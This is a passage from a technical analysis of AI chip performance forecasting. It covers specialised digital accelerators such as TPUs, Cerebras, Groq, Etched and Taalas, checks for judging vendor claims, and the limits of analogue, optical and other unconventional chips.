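Rubin's 32-bit speed without tensor cores is 1.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Nvidia's flagship AI chips therefore first reached the predicted range in 2026, later than some other GPUs. This neither confirms nor refutes the forecast, because the top of the range is almost eight times higher and the period in which the forecast predicts a stall has not begun. Per die, Rubin's speed is 0.65 × 10¹⁴, which is still below the range. The forecast would clearly be wrong if a chip with only a few dies went well past 10¹⁵ on this measure.

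The forecast has been a much less useful guide to AI computing. Since 2022 Nvidia has gained most from tensor cores, shorter number formats and extra dies, which the model either excluded or did not treat separately. In a discussion of *Predicting GPU Performance* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter who appears to be a co-author expected progress to slow rather than stop, partly because specialisation might keep it going, which it has done so far.

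The forecast will be harder to meet in later years, because designers cannot repeat the move from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers. The industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues cite projects that the spacing between transistor gates will fall only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037. If the other dimension shrank by the same proportion, the same area would hold only 1.6 times as many transistors. Stacking transistors could increase density far more, and Hobbhahn and Besiroglu cite an estimate of 20 to 100 times today's level. But stacking also concentrates heat, so the chip could run all its transistors at full speed only if switching each one took much less energy.

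## How to judge a specialised digital chip

A specialised digital chip uses the same transistors as a GPU, so it faces the same physical limits. It can get closer to them by leaving out circuits that AI does not need. The gain depends on how much of a GPU those circuits still take up, and a chip without them can run fewer kinds of program.

### Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium

CPUs and GPUs use a lot of silicon for circuits that schedule instructions, guess which data a program will need next and keep copies of it nearby. Google left most of this out of its first TPU, which it began using in 2015. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017), in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, report that control circuits take up only 2% of the chip. It has about a dozen instructions and can only run models, so Google kept buying GPUs to train them. According to *Defying Moore*,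 an article on the economics of AI chips, other designs drop the 64-bit arithmetic that scientists use and the large banks of registers that a GPU needs for its thousands of threads.

The main part of a TPU is a systolic array, a grid of multipliers that pass numbers to their neighbours. The first TPU had 256 rows and 256 columns, and it multiplied a matrix as follows:

1. The chip loads a block of 256 × 256 weights into the grid. Each multiplier holds one weight.
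2. The inputs enter at the left edge, one per row. Each row starts one clock cycle after the row above it.
3. Each multiplier multiplies the passing input by its weight and adds the product to a running sum that arrives from above. It then passes the input to the right and the sum downwards.
4. A finished sum leaves the bottom of each column. It is one entry of the result.

Reading a number from a large on-chip memory takes much more energy than multiplying it, so this 256-by-256 grid saves energy by reading each input once and using it 256 times. When full, the grid does 65,536 multiplications and as many additions per cycle, or about 92 trillion operations a second at 700 million cycles a second. But a layer with only 100 inputs and 100 neurons would fill just 15% of the grid, and a program without large matrices would gain nothing.

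Jouppi and colleagues found the TPU 15 to 30 times faster than Nvidia's K80 GPU and an Intel CPU at running Google's models. Much of that lead came from using shorter numbers. The TPU's peak of 92 trillion operations per second was for 8-bit whole numbers, while the K80's peak of 2.8 trillion was for floating-point numbers. The comparison also left out Nvidia's newer Maxwell chips, because their memory lacked the error protection Google required. GPUs have since adopted both short numbers and matrix units. They now have so little instruction overhead that a new chip cannot repeat the first TPU's gain by removing it.

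Google's seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, has been generally available since late 2025, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). Broadcom, which supplies the chips to Google, shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that together they have the computing power of two million H100s. Google has split the eighth generation into one chip for training and another, TPU 8i, for running models. TPU 8i has three times as much fast on-chip memory as Ironwood. In simulations for *Coco* (2026), a paper on an AI assistant for chip designers, the extra memory helped only models with fewer than 64 "experts" (sub-networks, only a few of which run for each token), and only when users wanted an answer within two seconds.

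Amazon's Trainium is the same broad kind of chip as Google's TPU and also has a systolic array. Both companies designed their chips mainly for their own work and to rent out through their cloud services, though Google and Broadcom have recently begun selling TPUs to outside customers.

### Chips for running one kind of model

Cerebras and Groq tackled the memory wall by keeping a model's weights in on-chip memory, which is very fast but takes up a lot of silicon. Ironwood has 128 megabytes of on-chip memory, so holding a model of 8 billion 8-bit weights this way would take about 60 chips. Cerebras makes a single chip from a whole wafer. According to Willison (2024), this chip is 57 times the size of an H100, has 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory, and runs Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-weight model from Meta, at 1,800 tokens a second. The 70-billion-weight version, which at 16 bits per weight would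 not fit on three such wafers, ran at 450 tokens a second.

Groq spreads a model over many smaller chips. Nvidia agreed to pay $20 billion for Groq's assets at the end of 2025, DonanımHaber reported in *Nvidia'dan 48 kat daha hızlı! AMD, yapay zeka modellerini silikona taşıyor*. In March 2026, Nvidia presented a system based on Groq's technology, according to Outlook Business' *AMD To Acquire Chip Startup Taalas To Boost AI Inference Capabilities*.

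The start-up Etched went further and designed its chip, Sohu, for the transformer, the network type behind nearly all current language models. Hardwareluxx's *Etched und der spezialisierte KI-Chip* explains that Sohu fixes the transformer's matrix multiplications and data movements in hardware and runs at a low voltage to save power. In a June 2026 press release, Etched (2026) announced a working chip and more than $1 billion in signed contracts, and said that customers were testing its first rack-sized system. The release promises "best-in-class throughput and latency" but gives no figures. It also says that the system runs Mamba, which is not a transformer, so the chip may be less specialised than its reputation suggests. In August, Deutscher (2026) reported a further funding round in *Inference chip startup Etched raises $700M more at $21B valuation*.

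Taalas, a Canadian start-up, built the most specialised chip of all. The HC1 has the weights of Llama 3.1 8B built into its circuits, so it needs no external memory for them and cannot run any other model. Users can adjust it only with low-rank adapters, small extra matrices whose output the chip adds to the fixed model's. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, completed its purchase of Taalas in November 2026 for up to $2.9 billion, of which $1.4 billion depends on later conditions, according to the Russian-language report *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026). AMD plans to use the technology alongside its GPUs and has not named a product or a date.

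### Seven checks for a vendor's claim

A forecaster can apply these checks in order and stop if a claim fails an early one badly.

1. **Same model, same quality.** Both chips should run the same model and give equally good answers.
2. **Same number format.** Halving the number of bits can double the speed of any chip that supports the shorter format.
3. **Same batch size and response time.** A GPU is at its least efficient when it serves one user, and its total output rises steeply as it serves more at once.
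4. **Whole system.** Power and cost should include memory, networking, cooling and the host computer.
5. **Measured speed.** Peak figures assume that every arithmetic unit is always busy.
6. **Price paid by whom.** A manufacturer's cost, a buyer's price and a cloud customer's rent can differ several-fold for the same chip.
7. **Independent measurement.** MLPerf, the industry's standard set of tests, specifies both the model and the accuracy a system has to reach. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* lists the model, number format and software for each result.

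Independent results can contradict a specification sheet. SemiAnalysis found that running one large model cost 47% more on Nvidia's newer B300 than on the B200, although the two chips ran different software.

### The checks applied to Taalas

Taalas claims that HC1 generates more than 17,000 tokens a second for each user. Intelligibberish's *Taalas HC1* (2026) gives about 594 for Nvidia's B200 on the same model, 2,000 for Cerebras and 600 for Groq. By those figures, HC1 would be about 29 times as fast as the B200.

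**Model and quality.** The model has the same name on both chips, but according to beAroundHere's *Taalas Develops ASIC Chip Running Llama 3.1 at 17,000 Tokens Per Second*, HC1 stores its weights in 3 and 6 bits. Such short formats usually make answers somewhat worse, so Taalas would need to show accuracy scores for both chips.

**Number format.** The B200 can read 8 trillion bytes a second. With 16-bit weights, the model fills 16 gigabytes, which would limit one B200 to 500 tokens a second. It reached 594, so it probably used 8-bit weights. If 4-bit weights doubled its speed, HC1's lead would fall from 29 times to about 14 times.

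**Batch size and response time.** Taalas compares speed per user, which is the least favourable measure for a GPU. If HC1 serves one user at a time, a B200 serving 60 users at half its single-user speed would generate slightly more text in total than HC1. HC1 still responds much faster, because adding users never makes a GPU faster for any one of them. The test used 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, so it is weak evidence about performance in long conversations.

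**Whole system.** Taalas says a server draws 2.5 kilowatts. Each token would take about 0.15 joules if the server held one chip producing 17,000 tokens a second, or about 0.015 joules if it held ten such chips. Fitting large models is a bigger problem. Taalas's HC1 chip is nearly as large as an H100 but holds 8 billion weights, while the largest models have a trillion or more. Wccftech's *This new AI chipmaker Taalas hard wires AI models into silicon* reports that DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion weights, would need 30 chips.

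**Measured speed.** The figure of 17,000 tokens a second comes from a working chip. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* reports that the 12,000 tokens a second Taalas quotes for DeepSeek R1 comes from a simulation.

**Price.** The Kaitchup calls HC1 13 times cheaper than Cerebras, but it compares Taalas's estimated cost of 0.75 cents per million tokens with the 10 cents Cerebras charged customers in February 2026. Cerebras's price has to cover staff, idle machines and any profit. CNX Software (2026) repeats the claim that HC1 costs 20 times less to build than the Cerebras chip, but that is also a comparison of costs, not of the prices customers pay.

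**Independent measurement.** Taalas tested both its own chip and Nvidia's. The figures for Cerebras and Groq come from Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking firm.

Taalas has shown that a hardwired chip can run a small model extremely fast, but not that it improves price-performance tenfold. Its evidence for large models still comes from simulation. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* describes its HC1 chip as a technology demonstrator.

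### Why custom chips look cheap

Epoch AI estimates the peak performance per dollar of chips sold in late 2025, relative to an H100. Nvidia's GB300 scores 2.33, Amazon's Trainium2 4.38 and Google's TPU v6e 5.88. By this measure the TPU gives 2.5 times as much computing per dollar as Nvidia's best chip, and Trainium2 gives 1.9 times as much.

Epoch's prices for Nvidia's chips include Nvidia's profit, but its prices for Google's and Amazon's chips are what their manufacturing partners charge. If a fraction *m* of Nvidia's price is margin, the GB300's performance per dollar of production cost is 2.33 / (1 − *m*). Margin alone would explain the TPU's higher figure of 5.88 if *m* were 60%, and Trainium2's 4.38 if *m* were 47%. Nvidia's company-wide gross margin has been above 70% in recent years. At 70%, the GB300's figure would be 7.8, more than either.

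This calculation is rough, because Google's price includes its partner's margin and the GB300 is a newer chip than the TPU v6e. But it suggests that companies save money with custom chips largely by avoiding Nvidia's margin. Competition could extend that saving to other buyers. If Nvidia's margin fell from 70% to 30%, its customers would get 2.3 times as much computing per dollar. That gain could happen only once, and it is equal to about two years of progress at the present trend of 49% a year.

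The ranking can reverse when the comparison uses measured speed and rental prices. Aigazine's *NVIDIA widens 5x cost advantage as new benchmarks show lead* reports tests by Artificial Analysis on Llama 3.3 70B, with each user receiving 30 tokens a second. A million tokens cost $1.06 on an H100 and $5.13 on a TPU v6e. The TPU therefore cost 4.8 times as much per token, although its peak performance per dollar was 5.9 times better. One model at one speed may not be typical, and the rent includes Google's profit, but the gap between these results is large enough that forecasters should not treat Epoch's per-chip figures as measurements of real work.

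### The limit on a partial speed-up

Amdahl's law has a simple formula. If a fraction *p* of the running time becomes *s* times faster, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

For the earlier device, which does 90% of the work 100 times faster, this gives about 9.2. Even an infinitely fast device would raise the result only to 10.

The share of running time that better arithmetic can speed up is often well below 90%. *Defying Moore* measured how Nvidia's A100 GPU spent its time while training several models. The last column of the table applies Amdahl's law to those shares, assuming arithmetic takes no time.

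| Model | Time limited by arithmetic | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net (medical images) | 75% | 4.0 times |
| BERT (language) | 73% | 3.7 times |
| ResNet-50 (photographs) | 43% | 1.8 times |
| DLRM (recommendations) | 14% | 1.2 times |

Faster memory would raise these limits, which is why Cerebras, Groq and Taalas redesigned the memory along with the arithmetic. Other delays then matter more, such as the time a host computer spends setting up an accelerator for each task. *The Configuration Wall* (2025) examines this delay, during which neither the host nor the accelerator may be doing useful work. Each option that makes the chip more flexible adds to the delay unless the software can hide it.

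### The accelerator wall

A chip that passes every check still offers only a one-time improvement over today's hardware. Whether specialised chips can then keep improving faster than GPUs depends on where their gains come from. In *The Accelerator Wall*, Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019) used data on 2,613 CPUs and GPUs to estimate the gain expected from a chip's transistors alone, then divided each chip's total gain by that estimate. The result, the "chip specialization return", is the part of the gain due to better design, including software and algorithms.

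The performance per square millimetre of Bitcoin-mining chips rose 510-fold, with transistors accounting for a factor of 307 and design for only 1.7. Graphics performance on GPUs improved 13- to 16-fold, of which design contributed a factor of 1.0 to 1.6. The first specialised chips in a field can still bring an enormous gain. Bitcoin chips ended up about 600,000 times better than the original CPU, and only a factor of about 600 came from later improvement among the specialised chips. That later improvement depended on better transistors, as it does for other chips. On the blog Computer Architecture Today, Fuchs and Wentzlaff call design gains "non-recurring". They also point out that stable, highly parallel tasks are the easiest to build chips for, and the ones where designers run out of ideas soonest.

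Neural networks were an exception in 2019. On reprogrammable chips called FPGAs, better design had contributed up to a sixfold gain in a few years, though the fastest designs were ahead because they used more hardware. The study estimated that these chips could get only another two to three times faster. It assumed that transistors would stop improving at the "5-nanometre" process, which manufacturers have since passed.

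Google's engineers say that TPUs have overcome the "accelerator wall" described by Fuchs and Wentzlaff. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the peak speed of a TPU supercomputer rose 3,600-fold between 2017 and 2025. But a factor of 36 comes from connecting more chips and another factor of two from moving to 8-bit numbers, which leaves a 50-fold gain per chip. Each chip also draws about 3.4 times as much power, so 16-bit operations per joule rose 15-fold, or 40% a year. Rahman found the same rate for leading accelerators in general, which suggests that a decade of specialisation has kept TPUs on the industry's trend but not raised them above it. The paper does not separate the gains due to better transistors from those due to better design, so it cannot settle the disagreement with Fuchs and Wentzlaff.

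*Defying Moore* makes a stronger case for design. In its model, three generations of transistors, from 12 to 3 nanometres, bring at most a 2.9-fold gain on language models, because better transistors do not speed up external memory. It also describes a specialised chip, Galileo, that would beat the H100 while using the much older 12-nanometre process, but Galileo exists only as a model.

The history of Nvidia's chips supports both sides. Two design changes, shorter numbers and matrix instructions, gave them a factor of 400 in 12 years, far more than design gave Bitcoin miners. But designers have used up most of those two gains. Jouppi and colleagues also write in their 2026 paper that most AI accelerators now use systolic arrays and the same type of external memory. Fuchs and Wentzlaff treat such convergence as a sign of a mature field. Further gains from digital design alone will therefore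 probably be smaller.

### When models change faster than chips

Google's engineers recall that sceptics expected new kinds of model to make the TPU obsolete. They say an accelerator takes two to three years to design, manufacture and install. *Defying Moore* gives 18 months for the design and first tests, and Google built its first TPU in 15 months. A new type of model can spread while a chip is still being developed. The transformer made up 21% of the neural-network work in Google's data centres only 15 months after it was published. In 2016 a type of model called the LSTM made up 29% of the work on Google's TPUs, but the whole family it belongs to has since fallen below 0.5%, so a chip that could run only LSTMs would have become useless.

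The TPU has lasted because it is specialised for matrix multiplication, which nearly every type of neural network uses, and has a programmable unit for the rest. Its basic layout has not changed since 2017. Transformers have also lasted. Their share of Google's workload rose from 60% in 2022 to 74% in 2026, so a company that had designed a chip for them in 2022 would still have plenty of work to run on it.

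This is good evidence for chips like the TPU and weaker evidence for narrower ones. Transformers have changed internally, for example by splitting into experts, and the simulations of TPU 8i show how much the number of experts can matter. Etched has to assume the basic pattern will last several more years. One remedy is to leave some flexibility in the design, as *Area bloating and the future of specialization* (2026) recommends for accelerators in general.

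Each Taalas chip is hardwired to run a single model. Taalas says it can turn a new model into a chip in about two months. If a model stays competitive for a year, its chip is useful for the remaining ten months, while a GPU could work for five years, or six times as long. If both cost the same to buy, the Taalas chip would have to do six times as much work per month to match the GPU's lifetime output. This matters less for models that stay in use for years, such as one built into a household device. AMD expects GPUs to keep most of the market because they can run new models, according to DonanımHaber.

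### Running models and training them

Most of the narrow chips don't help with training. *Etched lands SK Hynix investment after betting on custom AI inference chips* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes Etched's chips as built only for running models. Training repeatedly changes every weight, which is impossible in a chip whose weights are part of its wiring. Training also needs more memory for intermediate results, and fast links between thousands of chips. Google connects up to 9,216 Ironwood chips into one machine for training.

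On-chip memory also helps less in training, where the memory wall is less of a problem. Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and learns from the good ones, is a partial exception. Chips like Groq's or Etched's could speed up the generation step, but a hardwired chip could not, because the weights change after each round.

Forecasters should therefore estimate the cost of running a model separately from the cost of training it. If they need a single figure for a company's computing, they can combine the two estimates using Amdahl's law. For example, if half of the computing budget goes on running models, and that half becomes ten times cheaper while the cost of training stays the same, the company can do the same work for 55% of the money, an overall gain of 1.8 times.

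## Analogue, optical and other non-standard chips

A compute leap in energy efficiency by 2036 would take roughly 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per joule, or 2,000 TOPS/W in the unit chip papers usually use. Ordinary digital chips are very unlikely to reach this, but their limits don't apply to chips that calculate with electric currents inside a memory, or with light. Engineers have built both kinds, and in some papers they claim gains of 100 times or more.

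### Calculating inside a memory

An analogue chip represents a number by a physical quantity, such as a voltage, instead of a pattern of bits. In analogue in-memory computing, the weights of a neural network stay in a grid of memory cells called a crossbar. Each cell stores its weight as a conductance, a measure of how easily current flows through it, as *ROMER* (2026) explains. The grid multiplies a matrix by a vector like this:

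1. The chip sets the conductance of every cell before the model runs.
2. It applies the inputs as voltages, one to each row.
3. Each cell passes a current equal to its voltage times its conductance (Ohm's law), which does the multiplication.
4. The currents from all the cells in a column flow into one wire and add up there.

Suppose a column has two cells with conductances of 2 and 3 microsiemens, and the inputs are 0.1 and 0.2 volts. The cells pass 0.2 and 0.6 microamperes, and the wire carries their sum, 0.8. A grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells does a million multiplications at once without moving any weights. Since fetching a number from external memory takes hundreds of times as much energy as the arithmetic, this could save a lot of energy.

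### What conversion costs

The rest of the computer is digital, so the chip needs digital-to-analogue converters for its inputs and analogue-to-digital converters (ADCs) for its results. *Compute SNR-Optimal Analog-to-Digital Converters for Analog In-Memory Computing* (Kavishwar and Shanbhag, 2025) reports that ADCs use up to 60% of the energy in leading analogue chips. *Memristor-based adaptive analog-to-digital conversion for efficient and accurate compute-in-memory* (Hong, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites one design in which ADCs take up 87.8% of the energy and 75.2% of the area. If converters use 60% of a chip's energy, then even if the grid used none, the chip would be only 1.7 times more efficient.

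The cost depends on how finely the ADC has to measure. *Benchmarking and modeling of analog and digital SRAM in-memory computing architectures* (2023) estimates it with this formula:

energy per conversion = (*k*₁ × *b* + *k*₂ × 4ᵇ) × *V*²

Here *b* is the number of bits, *V* is the voltage, *k*₁ is 0.1 picojoules and *k*₂ is a millionth of a picojoule. At 1 volt, a conversion takes 0.4 picojoules at 4 bits, 0.9 at 8 bits, 18 at 12 bits and 4,300 at 16 bits. The second term dominates above about 10 bits because of random noise. Each extra bit halves the gap between the levels the circuit must distinguish, so the circuit has to halve its noise, which takes four times the energy.

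An exact answer can need 16 bits, because the product of a 4-bit weight and a 4-bit input can take 8 bits and adding up 256 such products can take another 8. A 16-bit conversion would cover 512 operations (256 multiplications and as many additions) and use 8.4 picojoules for each, more than 100 times what a site full of Rubin GPUs uses for a 4-bit operation. An 8-bit converter uses only 0.002 picojoules per operation, but the chip discards the lower 8 bits of the result. Analogue computing therefore saves energy only if the neural network can tolerate the rounding.

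Designers are finding ways to reduce the number of bits converters need. Kavishwar and Shanbhag fitted the converter's thresholds to the sums that actually occur, which saved three bits in simulations of a 256-term dot product of one-bit numbers. Where noise determines the converter's energy use, saving three bits cuts that energy by a factor of 64. *Memristive In‐Memory Object Detection with 128 Mb C‐Doped Ge2Sb2Te5 PCM Chip* gives each part of a network its own precision, from 8 bits down to 3. In simulation, this cut the energy of one type of converter 22-fold with little effect on accuracy. *Analog in-memory computing attention mechanism for fast and energy-efficient large language models* describes a design that avoids most conversions by passing results between circuits as pulses. However, these circuits only approximate the functions in a standard language model, so the model has to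 be adapted to them.

### Noise and drift

Memory cells also vary from one to the next. Hong and colleagues built an ADC from memristors, devices whose resistance a voltage pulse can change, and simulated the effect of the 1% variation they had measured between devices. With 6-bit converters, the accuracy of a small network on ImageNet fell from 67.5% to 59.0%. They recovered most of the loss by using converters in pairs and exploiting the differences between them.

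In phase-change memory, which stores a weight in the structure of a glassy material, conductance also falls with time, roughly as *t*⁻ᵛ. If *v* is 0.05, a cell loses more than half of its conductance between one second and one year after programming. If all the cells changed equally, the chip could correct for this by scaling up every result, but *v* differs from cell to cell, which causes errors in the weights.

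### What analogue chips have run

The analogue chip with the highest published density comes from IBM and the memory maker Micron. *3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos et al., 2026) describes a logic chip bonded to NAND flash, the stacked memory used in phones and solid-state drives. The chip holds 24 million weights, each stored in four cells so that it can be positive or negative. The team programmed each cell to one of 16 levels, and the results were about as accurate as a digital calculation with 3- to 4-bit weights. A network with 11 million weights classified the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 test with 95.96% accuracy, against 96.39% in software. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, the gap grew to 3.2 percentage points. Software handled every step except the matrix multiplications.

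Narayanan and colleagues compare their chip with earlier ones. The last column covers only the memory grid and its immediate circuits.

| Memory type | Weights on chip | Task | Trillion operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAND flash (2026) | 24 million | small photographs | 4.2 |
| Resistive memory (2025) | 64,000 | handwritten digits | 20.7 |
| Phase-change memory (2023) | 8.5 million | speech recognition | 20 |
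| NOR flash (2022) | 76 million | detecting body poses | 5.2 |

A Rubin site reaches 7 trillion 8-bit or 14 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, including cooling and networking. At 8 bits, the best analogue grids are up to three times as efficient as an entire GPU site, but their figures exclude the rest of the analogue system. Including it can greatly reduce efficiency. The best complete chip in the phase-change project reached 12.4 trillion operations per joule, according to *Advanced Design for High-Performance and AI Chips*.

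The flash chip's main advance is its density of 4.8 million weights per square millimetre, compared with 66,000 for the 2023 phase-change chip. At that density, a model with 100 billion weights would need about 25 of the largest chips that factories can print, instead of about 1,800. This makes analogue hardware for a large language model at least conceivable now.

Language models would still not get the full benefit. *IMC-CLINIC* (2026) points out that efficient multiplication helps most while a model reads its input, and that memory overheads reduce the gain while it writes. Batching and long agent sessions are making arithmetic a larger share of the work, which favours analogue chips. Training would be much harder because it keeps changing the weights, and the flash chip has to program its cells one at a time.

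### Multiplying with light

Optical chips multiply numbers by dimming light. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the usual method in *LightMat-HP*. A modulator splits a laser beam into two paths, and a voltage delays the light in one of them. When the paths rejoin, the waves partly cancel, so the voltage controls how much light gets through. If one modulator lets through 50% of the light and the next lets through 40% of that, the final beam has 20% of the original power, which is the product of 0.5 and 0.4. To add products, the chip gives each one its own wavelength and sends them all to the same detector, which measures their total power.

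*Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) describes a processor built as a grid with nine inputs and three outputs. Each input is a beam of a different colour, and a modulator at each crossing applies one weight. A detector turns each sum of weighted inputs into a current, which an amplifier and an analogue-to-digital converter turn into bits. The light crosses the grid almost instantly, so the delay hardly depends on the size of the matrix.

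Precision is again the weak point. Gong and colleagues found that their optical multiplier worked well only up to 5 bits. They get higher precision by cutting numbers into slices, but multiplying two 8-bit numbers, each cut in half, takes four multiplications instead of one. A single pass through Meyer's grid had an average error of 19.4%. Averaging four passes reduced it to 10.9% but cut the speed to a quarter, and further passes could not get the error below about 3%. The system recognised 98.1% of handwritten digits, but only 72.0% of CIFAR-10 photographs.

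### Why only large grids save energy

Multiplying an *N* × *N* matrix by a vector takes *N*² multiplications, but the chip converts only *N* inputs and *N* outputs. If a conversion costs *E* and a multiplication inside the grid costs *e*, then:

energy per multiplication = 2*E* / *N* + *e*

Doubling *N* halves the first term, whereas a digital chip uses about the same energy for each multiplication whatever the size of the matrix. This advantage is the best argument for analogue and optical chips, but it lasts only until the second term dominates.

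*Monolithic Silicon‐Photonics Sign‐Sign Dot‐Product Circuits Toward Artificial Intelligence and Multiple‐Input Multiple‐Output Accelerators* gives numbers projected from measurements of a small circuit. A grid of width *N* draws 19.7*N* + 0.1*N*² milliwatts:

| Width of grid | Total power | Power per multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 watts | 19.8 milliwatts |
| 16 | 0.34 watts | 1.3 milliwatts |
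| 64 | 1.7 watts | 0.41 milliwatts |
| 256 | 11.6 watts | 0.18 milliwatts |

Enlarging the grid from 1 to 256 saves a factor of more than 100. Enlarging it further, by any amount, saves less than another factor of two because each multiplier still needs 0.1 milliwatts.

Meyer's system does too few multiplications per channel to match the energy efficiency of Nvidia's H200. It does 0.022 trillion operations per joule, based on the projected power of the complete system, against 5.65 trillion for the H200 by Nvidia's peak figure with sparsity. The optical grid does 27 multiplications with 12 input and output channels, or 2.25 per channel. To match the H200 at the same power per channel, it would need about 580 per channel, which would require a grid nearly 1,200 wide. Large language models have matrices big enough to fill a grid of that size, but the largest optical grids so far are 128 wide.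 Better converters would reduce the width needed.

The argument also depends on holding a weight in place taking almost no power. In *Photonic convolutional neural network with pre-trained in situ training* (2026), the small heaters that keep the optical paths tuned use 7.81 of the chip's 10.83 watts. In a grid where each weight needs its own heater, that power grows with *N*², so a larger grid does not reduce the heater power per operation.

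### The largest optical processors

The start-up Lightmatter has built the optical processor with the most convincing range of tasks. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* reports that it ran an image classifier, the language model BERT and a program that plays Atari games, with accuracy close to that of 32-bit digital arithmetic. The processor does 65.5 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit format in which blocks of numbers share a scale factor. It draws 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of optical power, so it does 0.82 trillion operations per joule. The H100, a GPU from 2022, is more efficient, at about 1.4 trillion at 16 bits. The optical processor has four 128 × 128 grids, and its designers told Physics World that a 512 × 512 grid would fit on one chip. If conversion between digital and analogue signals used all the power, the larger grid would raise efficiency fourfold,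 to about 3.3 trillion operations per joule.

For text generation, Lightmatter demonstrated NanoGPT, a model small enough for teaching that was trained on a small file of Shakespeare. The tests are not evidence about models with hundreds of billions of weights.

Lightelligence, a competitor, built a 64 × 64 processor called PACE. *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (Liu, Hua and colleagues, 2026), a review by the company's own staff, reports that PACE averages 7.61 bits of accuracy and takes 3 nanoseconds per cycle. It was about 100 times faster than a GPU on certain optimisation puzzles. This speedup is in response time on a task that suits the processor, and language models do not consist of such puzzles. *Memory in Integrated Photonic Neural Networks* (2026) reports an energy efficiency of 4.21 trillion operations per joule excluding the laser and 2.38 trillion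 including it.

China is also investing in photonic computing. When a laboratory for it opened in Shanghai in June 2026, the lab's director said that reaching the technology's theoretical performance would require solving fundamental scientific problems (Jiang, 2026, *Facing US chip curbs, China launches photonics lab to power AI*).

### Optical links are a different technology

Optical links use light to carry bits between ordinary electronic chips. They are much closer to wide use in AI systems than optical calculation, partly because a pulse that represents only 0 or 1 can tolerate noise that would ruin the result of an analogue multiplication. Lightmatter now concentrates on links, and acknowledges in its article that moving data would still limit overall efficiency even if the computing units used almost no energy.

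News reports often confuse computing with light and using light to connect electronic chips. *China supercharges AI with 100-fold faster optical chip breakthrough* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system from Peking University that connects standard electronic chips by light. A forecaster should count such links as an improvement to GPU systems, since the GPUs still do the arithmetic.

### Neuromorphic, thermodynamic, reversible and superconducting chips

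**Neuromorphic chips** imitate nerve cells. Each artificial neuron adds up its inputs and sends a brief pulse, or spike, only when the total passes a threshold, so inactive neurons use little energy. *Neuromorphic spike-based large language model* reports a spiking model with about a billion weights on a reprogrammable chip. It generated 161.8 tokens a second at 27.35 watts, while a comparable conventional model on Nvidia's A800 GPU generated 74.7 at 328.6 watts. The spiking model used 0.17 joules per token and the conventional one 4.4, a 26-fold saving. But the GPU served only one user, and slowly. An A800 can read about 2 trillion bytes a second, enough to read a billion 16-bit weights 1,000 times. With better software and a few dozen users, the GPU could probably close most of the gap. Neuromorphic computing lacks a large model that matches a well-tuned GPU's quality and total output.

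**Thermodynamic chips** use the random jitter that heat causes in small devices. A voltage makes one of a device's two states more likely, and many coupled devices then settle into probable combinations of states. This could suit AI methods that draw random samples, but nearly all the computation in today's language models is matrix multiplication. *Intrinsic annealing in a hybrid memristor-magnetic tunnel junction Ising machine* describes a closely related machine that solves optimisation problems with a randomly flipping magnetic device. The prototype has only one such device and uses it for each variable in turn. A useful chip would need a separate device for each variable, and would have to be demonstrated on a competitive AI model.

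**Reversible chips** avoid erasing information, so the Landauer limit does not apply to them. They charge each wire gradually and then return most of the energy to the power supply. Charging a capacitance *C* through a resistance *R* over a time *T* wastes about *CV*² × *RC*/*T*, so working ten times more slowly wastes a tenth as much energy, but the buyer would need ten times as many chips for the same speed. An H100 costs about ten times as much as five years of its electricity, so the extra chips would cost far more than the electricity saved unless chips became far cheaper. Start-ups such as Vaire Computing have made small test circuits, which are a long way from an AI accelerator.

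**Superconducting chips** switch using tiny pulses of magnetic flux in metal that has no electrical resistance. Each switch takes about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, about 500 times less than a gate in a modern chip. However, the usual designs work at about 4 degrees above absolute zero, where a refrigerator uses several hundred joules to remove each joule of heat, which cancels most of the advantage. Superconducting chips could still have an advantage because their wires lose no energy, they can run at very high clock speeds, and newer circuits use even less energy per switch. Researchers at Yokohama National University built a working processor with about 20,000 switching elements in 2020, while Rubin has 336 billion transistors. Superconducting chips also lack a dense memory that works at these temperatures, so a large model's weights would have to come from outside the refrigerator.

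### Claims and demonstrations

| Technology | Claimed gain | Demonstrated gain in energy efficiency | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogue in-memory | 1,000 to 10,000 times (Gelsinger, for chips that combine computing with memory) | up to 3 times a Rubin site at 8 bits, counting the grid only | working chips, up to tens of millions of weights |
| Optical calculation | 100 times or more | none for a complete system on language models | working processors, small models |
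| Neuromorphic | 26 times less energy per token | 26 times against a GPU serving one user slowly | prototype with a billion weights |
| Thermodynamic | no agreed figure | none on large AI models | laboratory devices |
| Reversible | no fixed limit | none on AI work | small test circuits |
| Superconducting | 1,000 times (Gelsinger) | none on AI work | small processors |

The most common error in efficiency claims for these chips is to count only the part of the machine that calculates. Taichi, an optical chip, reaches 160 trillion operations per joule, but that figure covers only what happens on the chip. *Seamless optical cloud computing across edge-metro network for generative AI* makes a similar omission and also uses a weak baseline. It puts the power use of its optical units at 0.119 watts per trillion operations a second, excluding the light sources, which are at the user's end. It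 puts the H200 at 20.6 watts, which gives the optical units an advantage of 174 times. By the figures Meyer and colleagues use, the H200 needs only 0.18 watts, so the advantage shrinks to 1.5 times. *What is next for LLMs?* concludes that photonic chips already lead by orders of magnitude, but it compares them with a GPU that does just 0.63 trillion operations per joule.

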